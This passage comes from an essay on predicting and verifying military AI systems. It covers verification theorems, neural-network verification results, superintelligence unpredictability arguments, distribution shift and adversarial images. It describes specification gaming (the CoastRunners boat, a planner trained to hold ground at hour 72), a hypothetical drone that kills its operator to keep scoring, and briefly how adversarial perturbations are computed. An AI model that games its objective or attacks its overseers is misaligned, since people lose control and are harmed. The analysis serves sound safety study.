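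Neither result is much of an obstacle to predicting the patrol drone. Moore's particle stores its memory in endless decimals, but air molecules jostling a real particle would scramble all but the first few. His theorem also concerns an unlimited future, whereas the drone lands within two hours. Irreducibility doesn't prevent engineers from running a copy of the software before the mission. If they give the drone's network a picture of the lorry full of pipes, it will produce a score in a fraction of a second. But the commander doesn't have the exact picture that the camera will take on the day.

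Irreducibility may also matter less when people need only a general prediction. In 2004, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed that large-scale patterns in some computationally irreducible systems of cells can be predicted without tracking each cell.

### From the theorems to advanced AI

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has done much to popularise impossibility arguments about AI. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey he wrote with Mario Brcic, lists Turing's and Rice's theorems among the limits on what anyone can deduce about AI. In 2017 he introduced the term "unverifiability" for the impossibility of fully verifying software and intelligent agents. In a single-author preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), Gumbau Mezquita credits him with the term and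 tries to define it mathematically. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) had already used Rice's theorem to argue that no one can guarantee that a superintelligent machine will stay contained.

Put together, the argument runs:

1. An advanced AI is a program that can carry out any computation.
2. Whether it is safe depends on what it does, and some programs are safe while others aren't.
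3. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can tell for every program whether it is safe.
4. So nobody can verify that this particular AI is safe.
5. So nobody can foresee what it will do.

Some people dispute the use of Rice's theorem even for machines in general. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) concludes that the theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being moral or contained. Even if the theorem does cover safety, it does not show that the safety of a particular AI is impossible to determine, because a problem with no general solution can have many solvable cases. For example, Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no procedure can tell for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers, but many of these equations are simple enough for schoolchildren to solve.

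Being unable to prove what a program will do also doesn't mean we can't predict it. The test engineer gave the drone's network a 99.4% chance of being right without glare. This was a good forecast, though the engineer had proved nothing about the network. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as an inability to predict an intelligent system's specific actions "precisely and consistently". In *On Controllability of AI* (2020) he accepts that statistical predictions can still do better than chance. His proof of unpredictability, which first appeared in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), relies on the machine being smarter than the person predicting it, not on Turing's or Rice's results.

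### Choosing programs that people can check

Some programs are easy to predict. For example, one that prints "hold fire" and stops will never order an attack on a hospital. Harder cases can sometimes be solved by studying the particular program. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* cited about 40 tiny programs that experts believed would run forever, although nobody had proved it. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, determined whether each remaining program of that size ever stops, and software checked the proof line by line. The collaborators also found a slightly larger program, nicknamed Antihydra. Whether it ever stops depends on a number puzzle that nobody then knew how to solve. Even tiny programs can therefore be very hard to predict, but weapon designers don't have to use such programs.

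An army can also use a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always gives a correct yes or no, but it allows one that is right whenever it says yes or no. A cautious army can treat "don't know" as a no. It will then reject some safe programs, and suppliers will have a reason to write programs that are easy to check.

Simple design choices remove some of the difficulties that writers derive from the halting problem. For example, *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) argues that nobody can be certain an artificial agent will always reach a decision. A designer can ensure that it does by adding a timer that returns "hold fire" if the program hasn't decided within two seconds, although holding fire may be the wrong decision.

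Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, describe a case that no timer would solve. A robot has two options, one of them clearly better, but it cannot compute which because the halting problem is undecidable. They admit that the case is artificial. The difficulty comes from the situation rather than the robot, and no known method would let a soldier do better.

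Proving how ordinary software will behave used to take an enormous amount of work. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. Their proof was about 200,000 lines long, for a program of about 8,700 lines. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), language models have become good at drafting such proofs. A separate program checks each proof and rejects any that contains a mistake, so nobody has to trust the model.

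### Finite memory

Rice's and Turing's theorems are about idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real machine with *n* bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ different states. If it returns to an earlier state without receiving new input, it will repeat itself forever. The halting problem is therefore decidable in principle for real machines, because a checker could run the machine for 2ⁿ steps, and if it hasn't stopped by then, it never will.

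In practice, a computer usually has too many possible states to check them all. A machine with only 300 bits of memory, enough for a short sentence of text, has 2³⁰⁰ or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A computer that checked a billion billion states a second would need more than 10⁶⁴ years to check them all. A drone's computer has billions of times more memory than this machine.

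Gumbau Mezquita raises another objection to relying on finite memory. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can confirm every statement that holds for all finite structures. A machine that rewrites itself might become any of a great many finite machines, so a guarantee would have to cover them all. But he concedes that one fixed machine can be verified at one moment. The patrol drone qualifies because its weights don't change after training.

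A proof also does not have to check a program's states one at a time. For example, one can prove, without adding up every pair, that the sum of two even numbers is even.

### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated range. Verifying the drone's image network is difficult because there are so many possible pictures. The halting problem doesn't arise, because the network does a fixed number of calculations for each picture and then stops.

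Many verifiers deal with this by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. Consider one unit of a network, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0.1:

output = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.1)

Suppose x₁ ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.3. The output is lowest, at 0.6, when x₁ is 0.4 and x₂ is 0.3, and highest, at 1.2, when x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.1. The verifier passes the range from 0.6 to 1.2 to the next layer and repeats the calculation until it has a range for the final score. If the top of that range is below 0.9, the drone will not fire in response to any picture in the starting range.

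The calculated range is often too wide, because the verifier combines the worst cases of different units even when they can't happen together. If the final range runs from 0.7 to 0.95, for example, the true maximum might still be below 0.9. The verifier then splits the starting range into smaller pieces and checks each one. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the size of the network.

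Researchers hold an annual competition for these tools. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Thirteen tools took part in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the requirement in 1,982 cases and finding an input that broke it in 1,182. The table shows some of its results. Parameters are a network's weights and constants.

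| Network | Parameters | Requirement | Winner's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turn advice obeys set rules | 139 proved, 47 broken, of 186 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 18 proved, of 18 |
| Medium image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 127 proved, 33 broken, of 200 |
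| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives small pixel changes | 123 proved, of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 0 proved, 36 broken, of 45 |
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | Flight stays stable | 68 proved, 12 broken, of 80 |

Size is only part of what makes a network hard to verify. VGG16 is about two thousand times larger than the vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, but some of its problems allowed only a single pixel to change. The team behind α,β-CROWN, which proposed the transformer problems, had also left out the easiest ones. Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 transformer problems as proved. That result needs checking, because the set contains hardly any false requirements and so wouldn't expose a tool that wrongly reported everything as proved. ACT also gave ten wrong answers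 elsewhere in the competition.

The traffic-sign networks labelled between 82% and 96% of German signs correctly in ordinary tests, but the winning verification tool could prove none of the 45 requirements and found pictures that broke 36 of them. A network can evidently score well in tests and still fail on many pictures close to the test pictures.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Even the winner gave one incorrect answer, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no incorrect answers, though its two researchers had an AI model write most of it in two months. Many of the tools assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers, which can change the result in borderline cases.

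Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this can reduce their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe classifiers of small photographs that were trained to resist changes of up to 2 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. One of them labels 83.5% of ordinary pictures correctly, and for 66.0% of the pictures engineers can prove that no change of that size would make the label wrong. For a similar network trained to resist changes of up to 8 steps, the figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%. A targeting network that is easier to verify might therefore make more mistakes.

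### Proofs about language models

Language models are much harder to verify because they can receive so many different texts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts only 20 items long, and an intelligence briefing is much longer. A verifier needs a narrower set of texts with some structure it can use.

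So far, researchers have mostly verified parts of small models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves limits on how the first two layers of GPT-2, a model from 2019, distribute their attention among words. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify properties of individual layers in several small models and state that verifiers do not yet scale to a full model. Even a verifier that did scale could not prove some requirements, because the models do not meet them. One such requirement is that replacing a word in a sentence with a synonym should not change the model's prediction of the next word. In their tests, GPT-2's prediction changed 21% of the time.

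A method called BEAVER (2025) can handle much larger models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, because it analyses only one prompt at a time. It explores the replies the model might give to that prompt and adds up their probabilities. Suppose it finds that replies with a total probability of 90% obey a rule and replies with a total probability of 2% break it. The remaining 8% could go either way, so the chance of breaking the rule is between 2% and 10%. Exploring more replies narrows this range. The paper applies the method to leaks of private information, insecure code and toxic language. For an AI military adviser, a similar result would cover one exact briefing, and changing a sentence in the briefing would require a new calculation.

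### What a proof about software leaves out

Suppose engineers prove that the patrol drone's software never orders an attack on any coordinates on its list of protected sites. Even if the proof is correct, the drone could still hit a hospital. The hospital might have opened last week and be missing from the list, an enemy might be feeding the drone a false position, or the missile might veer off course. The proof covers only what the software does with the data it has, so it can't rule out these failures.

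For a network that labels camera images, it is hard even to state the right requirement, because nobody can write a mathematical description of every picture that shows a civilian lorry. Verifiers therefore usually start with one picture and prove that the network's label stays the same if the pixels change slightly. If the network has wrongly labelled the lorry a military vehicle, the proof only shows that the network will make the same mistake on nearly identical pictures.

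The changes are often tiny. In one set of competition problems, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a fraction of a thousandth of a degree. The winner proved 93 of the set's 100 requirements, but a drone in a light wind moves much further between two frames than the camera does in these problems.

Researchers can cover more varied scenes by replacing part of the world with a model of it. One competition network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images, and a second network generates those images from the aircraft's position. The winner proved 59 of the 60 requirements, but the proofs apply only to images that the second network can generate, which may not include a taxiway covered in snow. The quadrotor proofs also rely on a model, a small network that approximates how a quadrotor moves. Engineers have to fly a real quadrotor to find out whether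 it moves that way.

### What survives of the argument

Rice's theorem shows that a defence ministry will never have a tool that can correctly determine, for every program a supplier might send, whether it will behave as required. The ministry can still require a proof of this with each program and reject those that come without one. This works best for small programs with a precise job, such as checking coordinates against a list, and much less well for large neural networks that interpret pictures or text. These networks are difficult because they are large and because it is hard to state what they should do, so better tools may reduce the difficulty.

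The theorem matters more for systems that change themselves. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no procedure can always tell whether a safe program will still be safe after its next modification. A developer can have the system reject any change that lacks a proof of safety, but he considers this a sacrifice because it also blocks some useful changes. That loss may be acceptable in a weapon, since commanders rarely want a missile that can make every useful change to itself.

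An AI agent that writes and runs its own code raises the same problem even if its weights never change, because each program it writes is new and nobody chose it for being easy to check. No checker can be guaranteed to catch every program that would order an attack on a hospital without also blocking some that wouldn't. Requiring a checker's approval for every program would therefore sometimes block harmless ones, perhaps in the middle of an operation, but letting the agent run anything it writes would leave no guarantee against such an attack.

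## Whether a more capable system can be predicted

In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had founded the study of control in animals and machines, began a dispute in the journal *Science* about whether people can keep up with machines that learn. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine can finish its task long before anyone has worked out what it is doing. People might eventually understand any machine they build, but too late to prevent a disaster, just as a car can hit a wall before the driver has had time to brake.

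Wiener's main example was an IBM program that played checkers (draughts). It reviewed past games and adjusted the weight it gave to factors such as the number and mobility of the pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of training, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener expected armed forces to use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the scoring of those games differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that counted as a win but destroyed the country.

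Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied four months later. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* records his main argument, that a machine has no will and, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer wrote. Samuel (1981) still considered Wiener's fears "largely unjustified".

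Samuel's own program is a good test of this reply. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but didn't tell it how much each feature mattered or even whether having more of it was good or bad. Within eight or ten hours of play, it learned to play better than he did. Samuel could fairly say that the winning strategy followed from what he had put in, but he could still be ignorant of it, just as a person who types two twelve-digit numbers into a calculator determines their product without knowing it. *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky, 1961) combines the two positions by arguing that a computer does only what people tell it to do, in a sense, but that people can tell it to search for solutions they don't know themselves.

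Samuel's reply is therefore more useful for assigning responsibility than for prediction. If a machine learns a ruinous strategy from a war game, someone chose that game and its scoring, but choosing them didn't let anyone foresee the strategy.

### The argument from superior ability

Wiener worried mostly about speed. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into the problem of portraying a mind more capable than his own. He tried to write a story about the first human with artificially increased intelligence, and his editor, John Campbell, rejected it: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can call a character a genius but still has to invent the genius's plans. Vinge later wrote in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that authors who tried to imagine the future in detail increasingly met "an opaque wall".

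Yampolskiy turned this difficulty into a proof by contradiction, which runs as follows:

1. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
2. Suppose that some person could accurately predict its decisions.
3. That person could then make the same decisions.
4. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
5. This contradicts the definition, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

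Chess illustrates the third step. IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If you could always predict Deep Blue's moves, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. Its programmers had built a player better than themselves, so they could not always predict its moves.

The proof has gaps. A person with a second copy of Deep Blue could predict every move of the first without being any good at chess. A patient person could also do the program's calculations on paper, as a reader noted in a comment on *Vinge's Principle*, a page on Arbital, a website that explained ideas about AI. Arbital limits the principle to people who have no machine to help them. With that limit the claim is sound, but it covers only what unaided people can do in the time available, which is close to what Wiener said. As with the drone's network, an army can predict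 its planning software's decisions by running a copy beforehand, provided it has the right inputs.

The fourth step also requires the person to predict every important decision. A novice can often predict that Deep Blue will recapture when its queen is taken, but this doesn't make the novice its equal. A forecaster who predicts each of Deep Blue's moves with 95% reliability has only a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of getting them all right in a forty-move game. The missed moves are probably the ones that make Deep Blue the better player. So the argument rules out perfect foresight, but a person could still predict many of the system's decisions.

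The argument also applies only where one side can be cleverer than the other. In noughts and crosses, many people already know the best move in every position, so no machine can surprise them by playing better. The argument is about systems that plan, so it has little to do with the patrol drone, whose network surprises people by mistaking a farm lorry for a military vehicle, which a person with a clear view would seldom do.

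### Foreseeing the result but not the moves

Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how people become less sure of a program's next move as the program improves, but more sure of how the game will end.

Chess ratings make it possible to put numbers on this. In the Elo system, a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A player whose rating is D points above the opponent's has an expected score of:

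expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a gap of 800 points, this is 1 / (1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Someone who can't play chess but can read two ratings therefore expects the stronger player to score about 99 points in 100 games. The formula is only approximate for gaps this large, but if it holds and there are no draws, giving the stronger player a 99% chance of winning every game yields a Brier score of 0.0099, which is better than the test engineer's 0.0237 for the drone. The same person would name the next move about 3% of the time by guessing at random among the roughly 35 legal moves in a typical position.

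The result of a game is easier to predict than its moves because a game can unfold in an enormous number of ways but end in only three. A much better player can usually steer the game to the same ending, whichever way it unfolds.

Arbital uses an imaginary chess program, RandomBlue, to show that you can know more about Deep Blue than how likely it is to make each move. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's possible moves. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both programs, but you should expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to play rather badly. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought very unlikely, the move is probably better than you realized, whereas the same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

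### Predicting from goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city in *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive. That confidence depends on his believing that the friend wants to get him there, can plan a route and knows the city.

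The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting the intentional stance. It involves treating something as a rational agent, working out what it should believe and want in its position, and predicting that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, which involves predicting from the laws of physics, and the design stance, which involves assuming that a thing will work as designed. Using the physical stance, the commander can predict that the patrol drone will come down when its battery is empty. Using the design stance, the commander can predict that it will fire at any object that scores above 0.9, and using the intentional stance, that it will go wherever it is likely to find military vehicles.

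Dennett's best-known example was a chess computer. A player who knows nothing about its circuits or code can still expect it to make sensible moves towards winning.

The intentional stance is much better for predicting success than failure. A commander who assumes that the drone competently seeks military vehicles will expect it to spare the lorry full of pipes, and so won't foresee the mistake.

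### When the goal is a different one

Suppose the chess player with the 800-point advantage is trying to lose, and the forecaster doesn't know it. The forecaster gives the player a 99% chance of winning every game, and the player loses every game. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.99², or about 0.98, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% each time. The player's ability doesn't help the forecaster, because the player is using it to lose.

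Training can instil a goal that nobody intended, and even a goal close to the intended one can cause trouble. Suppose developers train a planning program on simulated battles that last 72 hours, and score it on how much ground its side holds at the end. They think its goal is to win the campaign, but it may instead have learned to maximise ground at hour 72. Such a program might burn all the army's fuel to win what Wiener called a victory on points, leaving the tanks stranded on the fourth day. It would look excellent in every exercise that stopped after three days.

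Doubt about the goal therefore limits how confident anyone can be in the result. If a commander is 90% sure that the planner has the intended goal, and a planner with that goal would achieve it 99% of the time, the probability that it has the goal and achieves it is 0.90 × 0.99, or about 89%. A planner that never failed would raise this only to 90%. (These figures leave out the chance that a planner with another goal might happen to produce the result the army wants.) To be more confident than that, she needs evidence about the goal, which more victories in the same three-day exercises would not provide.

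Some things about a system remain predictable even when its goal is unknown. Arbital gives the example of a huge alien machine with superconducting cables. People who found it could guess from the cables that it carries electrical power without knowing what the power is for. Similarly, an enemy general will almost certainly want fuel and working bridges, even if his final objective is unknown. Yampolskiy also quotes two early critics of Vinge. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics rule out many futures, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested predicting what superintelligent machines will do from the values of the people who create them. Bostrom's suggestion works only if those people succeed in passing on their values, which is in doubt here.

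A system's means of action also limit what it can do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows that it won't knock over the board. A planner that can only display text can't launch a missile itself, though it may convince an officer to launch one.

### Plans that look like mistakes

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game placed a stone where strong players normally would not. Fan Hui, a professional player who was judging the match, recalled thinking that people never play there because "it's just bad". AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would make the move. Later analysis suggested that the move won the game, although some observers thought the position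 stayed balanced long afterwards.

Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance". He expects much of the military value of AI advice to come from it, because a plan that the commander's own staff would never have considered may also surprise the enemy. He imagines a program that recommends sending a tank into a town, where infantry could easily ambush it. The program may have calculated that the streets are probably clear of enemy infantry, and that only a tank can reach a vital bridge before the enemy finishes fortifying it. But the commander may see only a plan that breaks a basic rule of tactics and puts the crew in danger.

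People can sometimes explain a surprising move once they know what the program is designed to achieve. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so it would choose a 90% chance of a narrow win over an 89% chance of a crushing one. People tend to like crushing wins and treat a big lead as a sign that they are likely to win. Simpson also describes an AI pilot that won a series of simulated dogfights 5–0, largely by firing while flying straight at its opponent. Human pilots may not practise this because it risks a collision. A program that gives no special weight to its own survival is more likely to choose such a tactic than a pilot is, and an air force would want to know this before copying the tactic.

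Move 37 also shows that people can later understand a decision they could not foresee. Fan Hui explained afterwards that the move had made all the earlier stones work together. Hill and Blair (2025) argue in *Alien Oracles*, an essay on the defence website War on the Rocks, that the more creative an AI's strategy is, the harder it will be for commanders to understand at the time. This seems too strong as a general rule. A chess player who would never have found a queen sacrifice can often see why it works after three more moves, although a commander has to decide before seeing how the AI's strategy plays out.

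### Whether a commander may follow a plan she can't explain

Hill, who teaches at the US Army War College, and Blair, an army officer, want commanders to be able to carry out such plans. They begin with General Ulysses Grant's campaign against Vicksburg in 1863, during the American Civil War. Grant abandoned his supply line and marched his army deep into enemy territory. His subordinate William Sherman expected a disaster but followed orders, and the city fell. Hill and Blair argue that commanders who reject an AI's baffling plans risk losing to an enemy who accepts them.

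One famous success is weak evidence for following baffling plans, because people remember fewer of the baffling plans that failed. Sherman also knew Grant personally, could argue with him, and could be fairly sure they wanted the same thing.

Simpson goes further and argues that commanders can have a duty to follow the AI. A hospital patient may refuse a treatment that nobody can explain, even if this worsens the chance of recovery, because the risk is the patient's own, whereas a commander risks other people's lives. If a plan is more likely to succeed with fewer deaths, Simpson thinks the commander has no right to reject it merely because she would prefer one she can understand. If she used the system as instructed and the result was bad, he would also move most of the blame from her to the institutions that approved it.

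Simpson makes this duty depend on the military knowing that the AI's advice is better, and he admits that this is hard to know. Before the battle, nobody can tell whether a surprising plan is less risky than the staff's own, and even afterwards nobody finds out how the rejected plan would have gone. The military can have a record of how the system's plans did in exercises, but an average from that record may be misleading.

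Suppose 89 of a program's 100 plans succeeded in exercises, compared with 70% of the staff's plans. The staff had thought 90 of the program's plans sensible, and 85 of those worked. They had thought the other ten reckless, and only four worked. The program is better than the staff overall, but the commander should reject the plans that look reckless. In Arbital's terms, the program usually resembles Deep Blue, but its surprising plans are more like RandomBlue's moves.

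If nine of the ten reckless-looking plans had worked, the commander would have some reason to trust them, but ten trials are very few. Even if the program's reckless-looking plans were no better than the staff's, with a true success rate of 70%, there would be about a 15% chance that at least nine of ten worked. The most valuable advice is by definition unusual, so the commander will nearly always have the fewest past cases for judging the advice that matters most.

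AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, played 4.9 million games against itself under the rules it would face in a match, and each game ended with a clear winner. Real wars are too few and too different from one another to learn from in this way, and training on simulated wars is only as good as the simulation. As Simpson notes, programs have beaten people at poker and at video games in which players can't see everything, so hidden information alone doesn't prevent a program from winning. But those games have fixed rules and an agreed score. In war, the enemy can introduce a new weapon partway through, and governments on the same side may disagree about what would count as winning, so no planning program can have a rating for war that means what an Elo rating means in chess.

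Hill and Blair propose having several independently developed AIs work on the same problem, much as artillery crews check firing data by calculating it twice. If the AIs agree, the plan goes to the commander, and if they disagree, people investigate. This could catch many errors, but only if the AIs fail independently. Suppose each of three AIs is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, all three are wrong in only one of every 1,000 cases. But if an enemy plants false intelligence reports that mislead all three in 5% of cases, they are all wrong at least 5% of the time, which is at least fifty times as often.

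The method also works against Hill and Blair's purpose for it. Any competent crew should reach the right answer to an artillery calculation, but a brilliant plan may occur to only one AI. The other AIs would then disagree, and the plan would go to people who, on Hill and Blair's own account, may be unable to understand it.

Hill and Blair also distrust explanations, because an AI can produce a plausible story that has little to do with its actual calculations. A commander can partly avoid this problem by asking for checkable predictions. In Simpson's example, the program could predict that there are no infantry in the streets near the bridge and that the enemy won't finish fortifying it before evening. A scout drone can check the streets and the bridge, even if neither prediction is the program's real reason for sending the tank. If the drone finds infantry in the houses, the commander has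 a good reason to keep the tank out of the town.

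## Why trained systems surprise people, and what war adds

Deep Blue surprised its programmers by playing chess better than they could, but trained systems more often surprise people by failing at something easy. In October 2020, an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated targeting software that could supposedly tell military vehicles from civilian ones. During the demonstration, the software marked a tree and a person walking in a car park as identical targets, according to Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*.

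### Conditions that differ from the tests

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained or tested a system and those it meets in use. Sometimes only the mix of familiar conditions changes. The patrol drone's network labels 75% of objects correctly in glare and 99.4% without it, and a tenth of the cases in its trials involved glare. If the army sends the drone north in winter, when the sun stays low, glare might affect 60% of cases:

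accuracy = 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.994 ≈ 0.85

The network is the same, but it now makes about five times as many mistakes, an increase the test engineer could have predicted from the date.

A shift is harder to foresee when the network relies on a clue that nobody has noticed. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from American hospitals. Pneumonia was far more common in one hospital's images than in another's, and a network could identify the hospital system from the image more than 99.9% of the time, so it could do well partly by recognising the hospital. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from hospitals that were not in the training data.

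More tests on images from the original hospitals would not have exposed the problem. Likewise, if most tanks in the drone's training photographs stood on churned mud, the network may be responding to the mud, and it would still score well in tests on similar photographs.

### Inputs designed to deceive

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to make a system go wrong. Popular Science describes researchers who put tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign so that the 3 looked a little like an 8. A Tesla in self-driving mode then accelerated to 85 mph. Other researchers stuck a paper label that read "iPod" on an apple, and recognition software classified the apple as an iPod.

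A person can see the tape and the label, but some alterations are too faint to notice. An attacker who has a copy of the network can work out how its error changes with each pixel, much as training does for each weight, and then shift every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the error larger. Suppose a unit receives 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If the attacker changes each pixel by 0.02 in the more harmful direction, the unit's total shifts by:

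10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. They typically shift the total by only √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02, a hundred times less than changes that all push it the same way. Dust and rain are more like the random changes, so a network can pass thousands of tests in bad weather and still fail when someone looks for its weak points.

Attackers don't always need a copy of the network they want to fool, because an image that fools one network often fools another with similar training. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia recovered unencrypted code from the drone wreckage, so attackers may also be able to get the network itself from a crash site. EFF, an American digital-rights group, has advised militaries to avoid machine learning where an adversary can control the input until people understand these attacks better and can defend against them. That advice would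 rule out the patrol drone, because the enemy controls how its own vehicles look.

### What the data leave out

Other failures happen without an attacker. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, argues that an autonomous system performs as desired only if the data it collects are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data its developers used. Battlefield conditions often prevent this. Soldiers can watch for an error that tests have revealed, such as a camera mistaking trees for civilians. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for a group of people, and this never happened in a test, they have no reason to doubt the sensor until after the shooting.

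Such failures can be inevitable and still surprise people. Suppose there are 1,000 odd situations like the radiators, and each turns up once in every 100,000 objects. Together they make up 1% of what the drone sees. A trial with 10,000 objects has about a 9.5% chance of including any given one, so it will miss about 905 of them. The testers can estimate how often the drone will meet an odd situation, but they can't list most of those situations.

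In UNIDIR's announcement of his study, Holland Michel called the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" is too strong for any single failure, though more accurate for the whole set. An engineer who thought about heat sensors in a town might well have thought of radiators, but nobody will think of all 1,000 failures.

One unnoticed error can also lead to others. In Holland Michel's example, a reconnaissance drone wrongly reports that an area probably contains no civilians. The soldiers who receive the report may have no time to check it before they fire a weapon, which may itself work perfectly.

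### The score instead of the aim

A system can also surprise people by doing exactly what its training rewarded. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, but not for finishing the race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished, but scored about 20% more than human players.

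Nobody at OpenAI had expected this, but anyone who knew the scoring could understand it immediately. Developers often find this kind of failure easier to explain than to foresee, because foreseeing it would require them to think of every way to earn points without doing what they want, rather than explain the one that occurred.

The best-known military example is a thought experiment. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missiles. Its operator sometimes told it not to attack, so the drone killed the operator. News outlets reported this as a real simulation. Hamilton then said he had misspoken, the scenario came from outside the military, and the Air Force had never run it. The story illustrates how a badly chosen score could reward a terrible action,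 but it isn't evidence that any system has behaved this way.

### Systems that learn in the field

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that could learn from its conversations on Twitter. Within a day it was posting racist abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it. The company had tried Tay out on varied groups of users, but not on people working together to corrupt it. (Some of the worst posts involved no learning, because users simply told Tay to repeat them.)

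Training on data that nobody has tampered with can also cause errors. A network uses the same weights to recognise many kinds of object, so adjusting them for one kind can worsen its performance on another, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A drone that learned during the winter to recognise tanks under snow might get worse at recognising ambulances, and nobody would know unless someone tested it on ambulances again.

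A system that learns in the field also lacks the reliable labels that developers use in training. If the drone fires at a lorry and flies on, it may never receive data showing that the lorry carried pipes. A system that treated its own unconfirmed labels as correct would train itself to repeat the mistake. Homeland Security Newswire recommends limits on where and when such systems may operate, continuous monitoring, and a reliable way to deactivate them when their behaviour changes. Monitoring would reveal the mistake with the lorry only if someone found out what it carried.

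### What war adds

Self-driving cars have many of these problems too, but their engineers have advantages that weapons developers lack. Most development and deployment has taken place in San Francisco, and companies operating in the United States must report crashes that happen while the automation is engaged. Engineers can therefore study years of failures on the same streets, including rival companies' failures. *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) describes an analysis that sorted the San Francisco crashes into four general types, including missed detections.

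Weapons developers have much less to study. There may be few pictures of a new enemy vehicle, and armies often classify both the pictures and the records of how their own weapons failed. Nobody can recreate in testing how a town will look under bombardment, with refugees on the roads and half the buildings down. A strike that was justified when the drone took off may also be unlawful by the time it arrives, if the soldiers it was sent to attack have surrendered.

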